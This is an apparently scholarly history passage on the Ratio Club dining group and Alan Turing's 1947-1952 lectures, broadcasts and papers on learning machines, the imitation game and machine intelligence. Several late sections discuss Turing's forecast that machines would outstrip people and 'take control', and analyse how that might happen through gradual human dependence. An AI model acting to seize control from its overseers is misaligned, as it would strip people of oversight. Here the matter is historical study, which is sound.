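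Good came to the club as Bates's guest on 7 December 1950, when Turing gave his talk "Educating a Digital Computer". Two days later Good wrote to apologise for having talked too much, and asked whether there was any serious objection to his joining. Bates answered that new members joined by invitation, but that he thought Good would be a great asset. Good became the twenty-first member, and Bates then closed the list, partly because the room was small. Good had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park and could have heard his ideas years earlier, so his interest in superhuman machines may not have started that evening.

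### What the members talked about

Husbands and Holland's list of 38 meetings is the best evidence of the club's interests. One of the 38, a two-day visit to Bristol in October 1952, never took place because too many members had to teach. Over six of the early evenings, nineteen members introduced their own work, in an order that Bates drew from a table of random numbers. The list also includes several visits and open discussions without a stated subject.

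That leaves 38 talks and discussions with a known subject. A session on the origin of life, which Pringle led at Cambridge in May 1952, brings the total to 39. They fall roughly into five groups:

| Subject | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Brains, nerves and senses | 15 | Noise in the nervous system; the size of eyes; control of muscles |
| Information, probability and mathematics | 9 | The basis of information theory; group theory; rational judgement |
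| Machines that learn, adapt or recognise things | 7 | Educating a digital computer; pattern recognition; statistical machinery |
| Philosophy and other subjects | 5 | Telepathy; a scientific basis for ethics; logical paradoxes |
| The origin and growth of living things | 3 | The chemical origin of biological form; development |

Some subjects could go in more than one group. Uttley and Sholl's talk on pattern discrimination in the visual cortex is counted here as brain science, although it was also relevant to machines. Moving one or two talks would not change the result much. Fewer than one in five of the known subjects concerned machine intelligence, and about twice as many concerned the brain.

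Much of the talk about machines concerned abilities that are easy for people. At the session on pattern recognition in May 1950, five members spoke and Ashby handed out a paper arguing that recognition is largely classification. He wondered whether one could divide the information in a pattern into a part that identifies its class and a part that identifies the details. Identifying a handwritten letter of the alphabet, for example, takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, if all 26 letters are equally likely. The slant of the strokes and the colour of the ink may carry many more bits, but a reader who only wants to know the letter can ignore them. In his own handout, Walter connected pattern recognition with intelligence, noting that only the cleverest people could find the patterns in the hardest puzzles of a well-known intelligence test.

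Five of the 39 subjects could plausibly have led to at least one of the four claims about machines and their makers. Turing's talk on educating a computer is the closest, because a machine that learns may come to do things that nobody built into it. MacKay's "Perils of Self-awareness in Machines", of December 1952, counts because the perils might have been to people. In a 1951 article, MacKay had complained that comparisons between the calculating machines of the day and brains "befog the real issue", which for him was how far an artefact could in principle behave as a human mind does. He was therefore asking whether machines could equal people rather than surpass them.

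The other three concerned adaptive machines. Walter spoke on adaptive behaviour in February 1951, and in November 1952 he opened a discussion of learning machines, centred on Ashby's *Design for a Brain*. In between, Ashby spoke on "Statistical Machinery", by which he meant machines whose designer fixes only the general statistics of the parts and leaves their connections to chance. The designer does not know exactly what he has built, which makes it easier to imagine that the machine will do something he could not. But no title on the list mentions a machine that beats its designer, improves itself or escapes control.

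A topic's absence from the list of talk titles is weak evidence that members didn't discuss it, since they came mainly for the discussion. In 1950, for example, Ashby and Gold argued at a meeting about how much information it takes to specify a machine, but none of the titles mention this. Powell and Harper also record that Bates and Ashby exchanged letters in May 1953 about Ashby's article on whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. So members did discuss at least the first claim, that a machine can beat its designer at a task. Their recollections were sometimes more modest. Half a century later, Gold recalled that seeing a robot tortoise demonstrated at a meeting had made him wonder about self-steering lawnmowers.

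### Ashby's 28 topics

Ashby had the best reason to raise the larger claims, because he had already published a warning about a machine that would take charge of the economy. In February 1950 he sent the club a list of subjects to discuss, and on 15 May he produced a longer version with 28 topics. Eleven of these mention machines or mechanisms, almost always to learn about brains or living things. He asked what can be learned about biological memory from mechanical memory, how well machines had imitated the conditioned reflex (as in Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a signal for food), and whether delays in carrying information affect machines and brains in the same way.

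Only Ashby's sixteenth topic comes close to the idea of a machine that exceeds its designer. In it he asks what principles must govern a machine that "has to work out its own formulae for prediction", as the brain does. A machine that found a formula its designer did not know might predict better than the designer. But Ashby doesn't say this, and he may only have wanted to know how brains predict without a designer to supply the formulae.

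In three other topics, he asked which economic "vicious circles" cybernetics could explain, and how to reorganise the civil service and the economic system to improve them "cybernetically". These topics resemble his 1948 fantasy, except that people rather than a machine would do the reorganising, and cybernetics would supply only the principles. No topic on the club's list concerns machines that pursue their own interests.

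The list also had stranger topics, including extrasensory perception and a machine for which time would be a complex number, which Ashby thought might have some application to spiritualism. The last topic in the February version, for use if all else failed, was the effect of alcohol on control and communication, "with practical work". Members took up several of the suggestions. Pringle spoke on noise in the nervous system, Walter on machines that imitate life, and Bates on telepathy. Extrasensory perception came up again at a meeting on probability. Good, who worked for British intelligence, had brought the director of the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, to that meeting.

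When Ashby was free to choose what to discuss with a group of friends, he mostly asked about the brain. This fits Bates's aim of using cybernetics to understand the nervous system. It doesn't follow that Ashby had lost interest in machines that outdo people, since he returned to the subject in print.

### Barlow and redundancy

The club's clearest success was in the study of the senses. Horace Barlow was a doctoral student in Cambridge when Bates invited him to join. Bates enclosed copies of Shannon's papers on information theory, which were hard to get in Britain, with a note that they were important. Barlow learned more at the meetings, above all from Woodward, who worked on the mathematics of radar and explained it very well to biologists. Over the following decade Barlow used information theory to develop an account of how the senses deal with more information than the brain could otherwise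 handle.

The central idea is redundancy, the part of a signal that repeats what the receiver could already work out. Two neighbouring light receptors in an eye are enough to illustrate it. Suppose that each reports light or dark equally often, and that they agree nine times in ten because neighbouring points in a scene usually look alike. Either receptor alone yields one bit, so two nerve fibres could carry two bits between them. But the brain can guess the second report from the first and be right 90% of the time, so the second report adds only about 0.47 bits. The pair carries 1.47 bits, and the redundancy is

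1 − H / Hₘₐₓ = 1 − 1.47 / 2 ≈ 0.27

where H is the information the fibres actually carry and Hₘₐₓ is the most they could carry.

A better code can send the same information with less activity. The first fibre still signals the state of the first receptor, but the second fibre fires only when the two receptors differ. The brain can work out the state of both receptors from these two signals. If each fibre originally fired for light and stayed silent for dark, the pair fired once per moment on average. With the new code they fire 0.6 times, because the second fibre is silent nine times in ten. When it fires, it signals something the brain could not have predicted, such as the edge of an object.

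In a 1953 article on the frog's retina, Barlow suggested that certain cells act as fly detectors. On this account the eye picks out what the frog needs to know instead of sending the brain a complete picture. In papers of 1959 and 1961 he went further and proposed that the nervous system recodes sensory messages in a series of steps, each of which removes some redundancy.

Barlow later gave up part of the theory. New data on nerve cells made it hard to maintain that the brain simply removes redundancy, and he argued instead that the brain uses it. In 2001 he and A. R. Gardner-Medwin showed that redundancy can make learning more efficient by reducing the overlap between patterns of activity. Even so, the club's influence is unusually well documented. Bates's invitation and Woodward's talks on information theory came before the research, and Barlow said in 2001 that much of his later work came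 from the club's evenings.

Nobody has traced an equally clear path from the club to a machine. The best candidate is Uttley's work on machines that learn by estimating conditional probabilities, or how likely one event is once another has happened. Good led several discussions on probability, and Husbands and Holland think these may have influenced Uttley. By the mid-1950s Uttley's group had electronic and hydraulic devices that could draw simple inferences of this kind.

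### Who paid for the work

Most members worked for the state or for bodies that depended on it, but three did not. Their employers when they joined were as follows:

| Employer | Members |
|---|---|
| Cambridge University | Barlow, Gold, Hick, Pringle, Rushton |
| Colleges of the University of London | Little, MacKay, Sholl, Westcott |
| Manchester University | Turing |
| National Hospital, London | Bates, Dawson, Merton, Slater |
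| Maudsley Hospital, London | McLardy |
| Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), Malvern | Uttley, Woodward |
| British intelligence | Good |
| Burden Neurological Institute, Bristol | Shipton, Walter |
| Barnwood House, Gloucester | Ashby |

The state's role is clearest at TRE, the main military research centre for radar and communications, and in Good's intelligence work. Bates worked for the Medical Research Council, a public body, and the neurologist George Dawson worked in its unit at the National Hospital, which had joined the National Health Service in 1948. British universities by then got most of their income from the Treasury. The National Physical Laboratory, another state institution, employed no members when the club began, since Turing had left and Uttley moved there only later.

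The Science Museum Group's *Papers relating to the clinical and experimental neuroscientific work* traces the Burden Neurological Institute to a private research fund of £10,000, set up in 1933 by the philanthropist Rosa Burden. The fund's trust built the clinic and laboratories that became the institute in 1939. After the war Golla fought to keep the institute out of the National Health Service so that its researchers could keep choosing their own projects. It did receive some public money, because nearby hospitals paid an annual fee for its services and it had served during the war as a hospital in a state emergency scheme. But no government department had asked for Walter's tortoises, which he built there in his spare time.

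Barnwood House was private too. It opened in 1860 with money from wealthy subscribers, according to the Barnwood Trust's *Building Belonging since 1860*. The Victoria County History's *Gloucester* (1988) records that it became an independent registered mental hospital in 1948, when committees of the new health service took over the city's other hospitals. It then had to compete with free treatment. Ashby's daughter Jill, in *Biography*, describes falling patient numbers and growing doubt that the hospital could survive.

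Barnwood House had hired Ashby to study the enzymes involved in electroconvulsive therapy. He and his laboratory assistant, Denis Bannister, built the homeostat as a sideline over about three months. The superintendent supported Ashby when he began writing *Design for a Brain*, so the hospital's subscribers and patients indirectly helped pay for some of the best-known ideas in British cybernetics.

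About eighteen of the 21 members therefore had jobs that can fairly be called "state-funded", but the term describes the homeostat and the tortoises poorly. The state contributed to the homeostat mainly by selling off war surplus. Nor did these machines come from a private programme to build artificial minds, since neither institution had one. The sociologist Andrew Pickering, quoted by Carrigan (2019) in *Cybernetics and the dual-edged sword of disciplinarity*, argues that cybernetics came "from nowhere as far as established fields and career paths were concerned". This fits Ashby and Walter, who did their cybernetics in the gaps between other duties. It fits Pringle and Rushton less well, because they had conventional careers in Cambridge and used cybernetics in established subjects.

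Members mostly paid for the club out of their own pockets. Woodward had to use part of his annual leave to attend, and Walter told Bates in November 1951 that he had trouble covering the fares from Bristol.

### Decline and the reunion of 1958

These difficulties nearly ended the club after two years. It met ten times in 1950 but only six times in 1951, and at three successive meetings at least half the members were absent. Most of the absentees lived outside London. In December 1951 Bates sent round a memorandum observing that the club had plenty of suggestions for talks but poor attendance. He suggested several remedies, including holding fewer but longer meetings and doubling the membership.

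The members chose to meet six or seven times a year, twice outside London. Meetings would start with tea at half past four and include two talks instead of one. The members also agreed to circulate a packet of informal ideas by post. The new arrangement worked at first, and the club met seven times in 1952, but it met only four times in 1953 and three times in 1954.

Turing died on 7 June 1954. The club met ten days later, and that evening Bates drafted a letter of condolence to Turing's mother at the members' request. He told her that Turing had come when he could and had "added something original" whenever he spoke.

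The last big event was a tour of members' laboratories in May 1955. At Malvern, Uttley's group demonstrated devices that classified patterns. At Barnwood House, Ashby showed his Dispersive and Multi-stable System, a machine he had designed to test whether randomly connected parts could learn. He never developed it far enough to demonstrate his theories fully. Woodward remembered a story, perhaps untrue, that an engineering firm received an order for random connections from a psychiatric hospital and telephoned to check that Dr Ashby was not a patient.

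The club met again that September, with many American guests in London for a symposium on information theory. This is the last regular meeting on the list of 38, but Powell and Harper found papers in MacKay's records about another on 19 January 1956. They also describe the 1958 reunion as the first meeting called since 1956, so the club may have met once more than the list shows.

Members had less time for evenings in London as their careers advanced and their families grew. Cybernetics had also become respectable, which left the dining club's members with less to rebel against. Lord Adrian, Barlow's head of department at Cambridge, had endorsed it as president of the Royal Society. Ashby would have preferred to turn the club into a formal scientific society with open membership, but the others resisted because they liked it informal.

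On 27 November 1958 nine members met at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington after a symposium there on the mechanisation of thought. They were Bates, Barlow, Dawson, Hick, MacKay, Sholl, Slater, Uttley and Woodward. Bates listed the absent members. Walter, Merton and Westcott had expressed regret, Rushton, Pringle, Little and Good had not replied, and Gold and Shipton had emigrated. He wrote "with expressed lack of interest" beside the names of Ashby and McLardy.

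Bates did not record Ashby's reasons. Ashby had rarely missed a meeting when the club was active, but by 1958 he had published two books, spent a year at a research centre in California and become an international figure. He may have felt he no longer needed the club, or he may still have been annoyed that it had rejected his plans for it. Neither Ashby nor Good was present when the nine members decided to end the club in its existing form. Someone suggested replacing it with a larger, informal symposium, and others proposed younger members, among them the psychologist Richard Gregory, but nothing came of either idea.

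### How much did the club matter?

Husbands and Holland base their high opinion of the club on what its members later achieved and said about it. Seven became Fellows of the Royal Society, and members wrote 14 of the 22 full papers in the first issue of what became the leading journal of information theory. Pringle wrote in 1981 that the club had been a most valuable stimulus when he was returning to biology after the war, and Gold remembered it as the only group that had understood his theory of hearing.

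Some of this is better evidence of Bates's judgement than of the club's influence. He had looked for clever people who were already doing the work, so many would probably have become eminent without the club. The papers in the journal came from a symposium in September 1950, a year after the club began, and much of the research behind them must have been older. Woodward and Westcott felt they had given the club more than they got from it. Ashby had worked on his theories alone for years, and Husbands and Holland find it hard to judge how much the club affected him. The evidence of influence is stronger for Barlow, because his theory depended on something he learned through the club.

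In *A serendipity of mavericks*, Williams reaches his lower estimate by judging the club as part of the whole British response to Wiener's book, including early computing, the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence. The two assessments conflict less than they first appear to, because a group can matter a great deal to its members and much less to the movement around it. Williams doesn't dismiss the club, though, and his programme for *Meat the Machine*, Manchester Digital's seminar series in 2026 and 2027, describes Turing's contact with cybernetics and with the club's members as central to Turing's later thought.

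The club may have influenced Turing's work in biology, since he explained his theory of how living things acquire their form to its members in February 1952, before he had published it. It seems less likely to have shaped his views on intelligent machines, because his 1946 letter to Ashby already showed his interest in modelling the brain, and he came to the club only when he could.

Williams holds that historians should look beyond the club. The evidence supports this view for the idea of machines that surpass people, because Ashby and Turing both published their arguments.

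## Turing's forecasts, 1947 to 1952

Turing first spoke in public about intelligent machines in February 1947, almost two years before Ashby published his warning about a machine that would run the economy. He returned to the subject every year until January 1952. At first he argued mainly that machines could rival people, but by 1951 he was telling audiences to expect machines to overtake humans.

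### Masters and servants, 1947

The subject was already controversial when Turing took it up. In November 1946, after the press began writing about "electronic brains", Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, told readers of *The Times* that the new machines could do only what people instructed them to do. Sir Charles Darwin, director of the National Physical Laboratory, where Turing worked, backed him in the same newspaper, writing that the machines would increase the need for thought rather than replace it.

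Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947 about the ACE, the computer he was designing. The University of Auckland's timeline places the lecture at Burlington House and calls it the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. The philosopher Jack Copeland later printed the text in *The Essential Turing*. Much of it is technical, but near the end Turing divided the people who would work with the ACE into masters, who write its instructions, and servants, who feed it cards and repair it. He expected the machine to take over both jobs. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants, and the computer could be given instructions for any of the masters' techniques once it became routine. He suspected that the masters would protect themselves by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish".

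On Hartree's point, Turing agreed that a machine that departed from its instructions would have made a mistake. But the instructions might include some that modified the others. After running for a while, such a machine might produce the results its makers wanted by a far more efficient method that nobody had foreseen. Turing compared it to a pupil who learns much from a master and adds much more by his own work. This is a modest form of the third claim, that a machine can improve itself. He also thought the ACE could probably beat an average chess player, but he didn't consider that very significant. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience.

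Turing also answered an objection from logic. In certain mathematical systems, no machine can sort every provable formula from every unprovable one, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would look for new methods and eventually find the answer. Turing replied that mathematicians make blunders while they look, and that people forgive these blunders. The logical limit applies only to machines that never make mistakes. He asked for "fair play" for machines, which meant letting them make errors and giving them the long training that every mathematician has had.

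### Training by pleasure and pain, 1948

While on leave in 1948, Turing wrote a report for the laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, in which he worked out what such training might involve. Hardly anyone read it at the time. Darwin reportedly dismissed it as a schoolboy's essay, and it was published only after Turing's death.

In the report, Turing considers building a whole artificial man, with cameras for eyes and wheels for legs. He says this machine would have to roam the countryside to learn anything, which would put the public at serious risk. He prefers to start with a brain that has almost no body and to try it on games, languages, code-breaking and mathematics. The brain should begin largely unorganised, as he believes an infant's cortex does, and become organised through training.

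One of Turing's designs starts with an incomplete table of rules. When the machine has no rule for a situation, it chooses a response at random and records it as a tentative rule. A pain signal from the teacher cancels all the tentative rules, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. For example, a teacher who wants the machine to print 1 for a red card and 0 for a blue one would send a pleasure signal when it prints the right number and a pain signal when it prints the wrong one.

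1. The table is blank. The machine happens to print 0 for red and 0 for blue, and it records both as tentative rules.
2. The teacher sends the pain signal. The machine cancels both rules, including the correct one for blue.
3. On a later round it happens to print 1 for red and 0 for blue. The teacher sends the pleasure signal, and both rules become permanent.

With ten cards and one signal at the end of each round, the machine would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rounds on average to get all ten right at once. The machine would need only about 20 tries in all if the teacher responded after every card.

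Turing's machine and Ashby's homeostat both search at random, but only Turing's machine keeps its old rules when it learns new ones. It therefore also keeps a bad rule if the teacher rewards that rule by accident. Turing trained such a machine by hand, on paper, and managed to turn it into a general-purpose computer. He admitted that his method was not much like teaching a child.

In the report, Turing described the second claim, that machines could surpass people in general, as a possibility that people don't want to admit. He thought this reluctance was as common among intellectuals, who had more to lose, as among others. Because the reluctance was an emotion, he saw little point in arguing against it and expected that producing the machines would have more effect. He answered the complaint that a machine's intelligence merely reflects its creator's by saying that a teacher does not claim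 credit for a pupil's discoveries.

### Jefferson's sonnet, 1949

Turing moved in 1948 to Manchester University, where his best-known opponent, Geoffrey Jefferson, was professor of neurosurgery. Jefferson gave the Lister Oration, *The mind of mechanical man*, at the Royal College of Surgeons in London on 9 June 1949. He argued that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it (Jefferson, 1949). He thought it would be easy to make a machine signal pleasure or grief, but that no mechanism could feel them. He applied the same test to Walter's tortoises, writing that a clever demonstrator might convince the credulous that such a toy was alive, but that another tortoise would soon find it a disappointing mate.

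Jefferson also feared that treating thought as mechanical would help political dogmas that harmed human happiness and would weaken the religious beliefs that supported good conduct. In a 1960 postscript, he described his paper as the first by a neurologist faced with the new computing machines.

*The Times* reported the lecture and asked Manchester for a response. Turing told the paper that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He included even sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair because another machine would judge a machine's sonnet better. In a published letter, a Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, then urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He warned that people might have to guard themselves against hostile machines, like the people in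 Butler's *Erewhon*. Two years later, Turing himself cited Butler when making a similar prediction.

The dispute continued at a philosophy seminar in Manchester on 27 October 1949. *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, a rough draft of notes from the seminar, records a discussion among Turing, Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Newman, who had brought Turing to the university, held that logic could not settle whether minds were machines. Those who denied that minds were machines believed that a machine could do nothing radically new, and Newman thought that this belief should be tested by experiment. Turing stressed that a universal machine can turn itself into any other machine.

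### The imitation game and the reply to Jefferson

Turing's fullest statement, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), appeared in the philosophical journal *Mind* in October 1950. It replaced the question whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questions. This forecast is weaker than people often assume, because the interrogator could still be right more than twice as often as wrong.

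The game was also Turing's reply to Jefferson. Turing argued that if only the feeling behind a sonnet proves that its author thinks, people can be sure only of their own thinking. In practice, they politely assume that others think too. He imagined giving a sonnet's author an oral examination, with questions such as why the first line compares someone to a summer's day rather than a spring day. He doubted that Jefferson would still call a machine an easy contrivance if it kept giving sensible answers.

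The Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays disagreed with Turing. In *Can Machines Think* (1952), he argued that if a machine said it had toothache, people would not take the words as they would from a person, and might suspect there was a gramophone record inside. Turing had conceded that consciousness was somewhat mysterious, but did not think the mystery had to be solved before deciding whether machines could play the imitation game.

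All four claims concern what machines can do, so none is weakened if Jefferson and Mays are right about feeling. A machine that felt nothing might still beat its designer at chess, design a better machine or take control of a power station.

### The child machine

Turing doubted that people could write a program for the imitation game directly. He estimated that he produced about a thousand binary digits of program a day, so a program of 10⁹ digits would take about sixty people fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed building a machine with the mind of a child and educating it. He guessed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

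The work then has two parts, the initial program and the teaching. As in the 1948 design, the simplest teaching uses signals for reward and punishment. Events just before a punishment become less likely to happen again, and events just before a reward become more likely to. Turing pointed out that this definition does not assume the machine has feelings. He had taught one such machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a real success.

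Turing also saw that rewards and punishments alone would teach far too slowly. Each one carries at most one bit, so a teacher who used nothing else could convey no more bits than the number of rewards and punishments given. A poem of 1,000 letters would contain about 4,700 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely. A child who had to find the poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would receive many blows. Turing therefore wanted another way to communicate with the machine, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders and state facts. The machine might start with a rule that made it act on the teacher's orders, and it could then learn many things after being told them once.

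Turing regarded learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and he thought a random search would often beat a systematic one. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count upwards from 51 or try numbers at random. Random guessing needs no record of earlier tries, and it cannot get stuck in a long stretch that contains no answer. Counting is faster in this example, because the only answer is 81, which it reaches on the 31st try, while random guessing would take about 150 tries on average. But Turing's argument was about problems with many good answers, and he supposed that many different kinds of behaviour would satisfy a teacher.

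Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned and then try another. He compared this process with evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped it would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who can see why a machine does badly can choose a change likely to help instead of waiting for a lucky one. The proposal involves learning at two levels, since each machine learns from its teacher and the design improves from one machine to the next.

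The child machine, which would learn from a teacher, gave Turing his best answer to Lovelace, who had written that the Analytical Engine could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. The programmer of an ordinary calculation tries to know exactly what the machine is doing at each moment, but the teacher of a child machine will often have very little idea of what is going on inside it. People write the initial program and give the lessons, but nobody writes the rules the machine ends up with. Turing also said that even ordinary machines often surprised him. He thought philosophers and mathematicians overlooked this because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

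The answer refutes the view that machines can do nothing new. But a machine can surprise people without outdoing them, as Walter's tortoises had shown. To train a machine to outdo him, a teacher must be able to recognise a better performance than he could give himself. That is often possible, since a race judge need not be a fast runner, but it is harder when the only way to check an answer is to work it out.

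The *Mind* paper comes closest to the third of the four claims. Turing wrote that a machine might help to make up its own programs and predict the effects of changes to its own structure, and he counted these among the "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, which implies equality rather than superiority. He mentioned the fear that people might lose their commanding position, but he neither confirmed it nor tried to dispel it, and he thought it called for consolation rather than refutation.

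Turing presented these ideas to the Ratio Club on 7 December 1950, about two months after the paper appeared. According to Husbands and Holland, in his talk "Educating a Digital Computer" he recommended machines that would learn during their lifetimes and, through a form of artificial evolution, across generations. Members remembered that he was at his best and that the discussion was unusually good.

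### MacKay's reservations

The club member Donald MacKay published his view in 1951, in "Mindlike Behaviour in Artefacts". He was more sympathetic than Jefferson and did not look for a human ability that no machine could ever match. He argued that anyone who specifies a behaviour exactly enough to test for it has partly specified a mechanism that could produce it.

MacKay thought the digital computer was a poor model of the brain. He preferred a mechanism in which chance played a regular part and experience changed the probability of each response. This mechanism would recognise an object by producing an internal response that matched the incoming signals, much as a person might recognise a shape by tracing it with a finger. He also held that behaviour could not settle every question about minds. An account of nerve cells and an account of what a person thinks and decides may both be true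 of the same events, one from the outside and one from the inside. MacKay was a committed Christian and did not think a complete mechanical account would make the personal one false.

In *Mind*, Turing had already replied to the first reservation. He admitted that the nervous system is not a digital machine, but argued that a digital machine could imitate it well enough for the game. For example, an analogue machine asked for the value of π might give a slightly inaccurate answer. A digital computer could choose at random among several values from 3.12 to 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely, and the interrogator would find it hard to tell the difference. Turing had little to dispute in the second reservation, since he too had set consciousness aside.

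### On the radio, May 1951

Turing reached his largest audience through the BBC. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes a series on the Third Programme, the BBC's intellectual station, where a typical broadcast had drawn about 90,000 listeners in 1949. That was a small audience for national radio, but thousands of times more people than the Ratio Club's basement could hold.

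The first three speakers disagreed about Lovelace's dictum. Hartree accepted it and said that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Newman doubted it, pointing out that even a program of moderate length can lead to operations too complex for its author to predict. Turing spoke third, on 15 May, and rejected the usual interpretation of the dictum.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing agreed that a computer can do only what people order it to do, but said that they need not know what their orders will lead to, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates. If a program did something interesting that its author had not expected, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

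Turing's main argument started from a point he had made to Ashby in 1946, that a suitably programmed computer can imitate any other calculating machine. So if the brain is such a machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing himself pointed out the weaknesses. The argument holds only if the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum physics rules this out. The computer would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. Above all, nobody knew how to write the program. Turing compared the task to writing about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to write.

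Turing then discussed why people disliked the idea of a thinking machine. It might think more intelligently than people do, and "then where should we be?" Even if people kept control, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the prospect of pigs or rats overtaking humanity, which nobody worried about because it would take millions of years. The danger from machines, he said, was much closer and could reasonably cause anxiety. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

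The talk raises the second claim as a real possibility. The words "even if" also hint at the fourth, since they suggest that people might fail to keep control, but the talk gives no reason why they would. Martin Armstrong, who reviewed it for the BBC's magazine *The Listener*, also disliked the idea of thinking machines but said it did not frighten him. He thought the idea rested on a misuse of words, because it implied that thought was mechanical.

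### "A heretical theory"

Turing went further in another talk, probably also in 1951. King's College, Cambridge, which holds the typescripts, catalogues *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951) as a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. According to a summary of the published text, the society was a radio discussion programme that the BBC Home Service produced at its Manchester studio. A guest gave a talk, and a panel then discussed it. Newman, Polanyi and the mathematician Peter Hilton were regulars.

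Turing again proposed teaching a machine, but this time he separated the roles of teacher and mechanic. A competent schoolmaster would teach the machine but would not be allowed to know how it worked. A mechanic could repair it and, if it had gone wrong, return it to an earlier state so that the schoolmaster could repeat the lessons, but he could not take part in the teaching. This would prevent anyone from secretly programming the answers. A tape of random digits would supply the element of chance.

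At the end of "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and considered the consequences. He expected great opposition, especially from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought they were probably wrong to worry, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it probably "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

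This is Turing's clearest statement of the second and fourth claims. It also implies a weak version of the third, since the machines improve through conversation, though Turing doesn't describe them designing better machines. He argues briefly but sensibly for expecting them to surpass people, because a person's training takes twenty years or more and is lost at death, while a machine could keep learning indefinitely.

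The last step is the weakest, because greater intelligence does not by itself bring control. The cleverest person in a country rarely governs it. Turing's reference to Butler may explain how machines would gain control, since the scholar in *Erewhon* fears growing dependence on machines rather than a revolt. If Turing meant control "in the way" Butler described, he was predicting that people would hand over one decision after another to machines that decided better than they did. Ashby had worked out such a sequence in 1948, while Turing relied on Butler's novel for the details.

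Surviving records show Turing making this argument to listeners in Manchester and to the BBC's national audience, but none show him making it at the Ratio Club. He may well have repeated it there over dinner, since he was still attending meetings in 1952.

### The discussion of January 1952

*Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952) is a discussion between Turing, Newman, Jefferson and Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, who chaired it. The BBC recorded it on 10 January and broadcast it on 14 and 23 January.

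Turing would not define thinking, and said that if he had to, he could only call it a sort of buzzing inside his head. He proposed a new form of his test, in which a jury with no special knowledge of machines questions a machine that is pretending to be a man. The machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury. When Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine had any chance of passing with no questions barred, Turing agreed and said it would take at least a hundred years.

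This forecast is for a harder test than the fifty-year forecast in *Mind*, so it is not necessarily more cautious. In 1950 Turing had allowed only five minutes of questions and required the interrogator to be wrong at least three times in ten. Neither date is a forecast of when machines would surpass people. For that he had given only an outer limit of a thousand years.

Turing also admitted that he had needed to give a machine a great deal of tuition before he got any results. Jefferson asked who had been learning, Turing or the machine, and Turing supposed that they both had. It was a good question, because if the teacher has to keep adjusting the lessons until the machine gets them right, much of the intelligence in the result may still be the teacher's.

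The broadcast was Turing's last defence of intelligent machines on the radio. The next month he wrote to his friend Norman Routledge that Jefferson had been rather disappointing. By then he was facing prosecution for a homosexual relationship, and he feared that people would some day argue that Turing believes machines think, Turing lies with men, and therefore machines do not think.

### Was Turing joking?

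Readers have questioned Turing's seriousness since his remark about sonnets. The *British Medical Journal* commented in 1949 that he probably did not mean it "to be taken too seriously". Copeland dismissed the predictions that machines would take control as "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), reads them as gentle mockery of people who feared runaway machines, though she allows that the humour had a serious edge.

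Bernardo Gonçalves, who has studied Turing's irony at length, reads the remarks as satire of intellectuals in positions of power, who were happy to see machines replace clerks but insisted that their own work was beyond any machine. In *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), Gonçalves writes that Turing feared such people would try to undermine intelligent machines to keep their dominance. He also suggests that suspicion of machines controlled by a few people may have helped motivate the child machine, which an individual could own and bring up.

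The first part of this reading has good support, because Turing returned to the idea too consistently for it to be a passing joke. In 1947 he described masters protecting their jobs with gibberish, in 1948 he wrote that intellectual people had more to lose, and in 1951 he described intellectuals fearing unemployment. The second part has much less support. Newman recalled Turing imagining proud owners who would repeat the funny things their machines had said that morning, but Turing never argued in these texts that private ownership of machines would spread power. In 1947 he expected the servants to lose their jobs as well as the masters, and he did not say how they would live.

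Turing could joke about his audience and still mean his forecast. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the *Mind* paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle, yet the paper contains dates, storage capacities and a research plan. Another friend, Denis Williams, said that in Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". The joke about intellectuals who fear being replaced also depends on the forecast, because their fear is only worth mocking if machines might really replace them.

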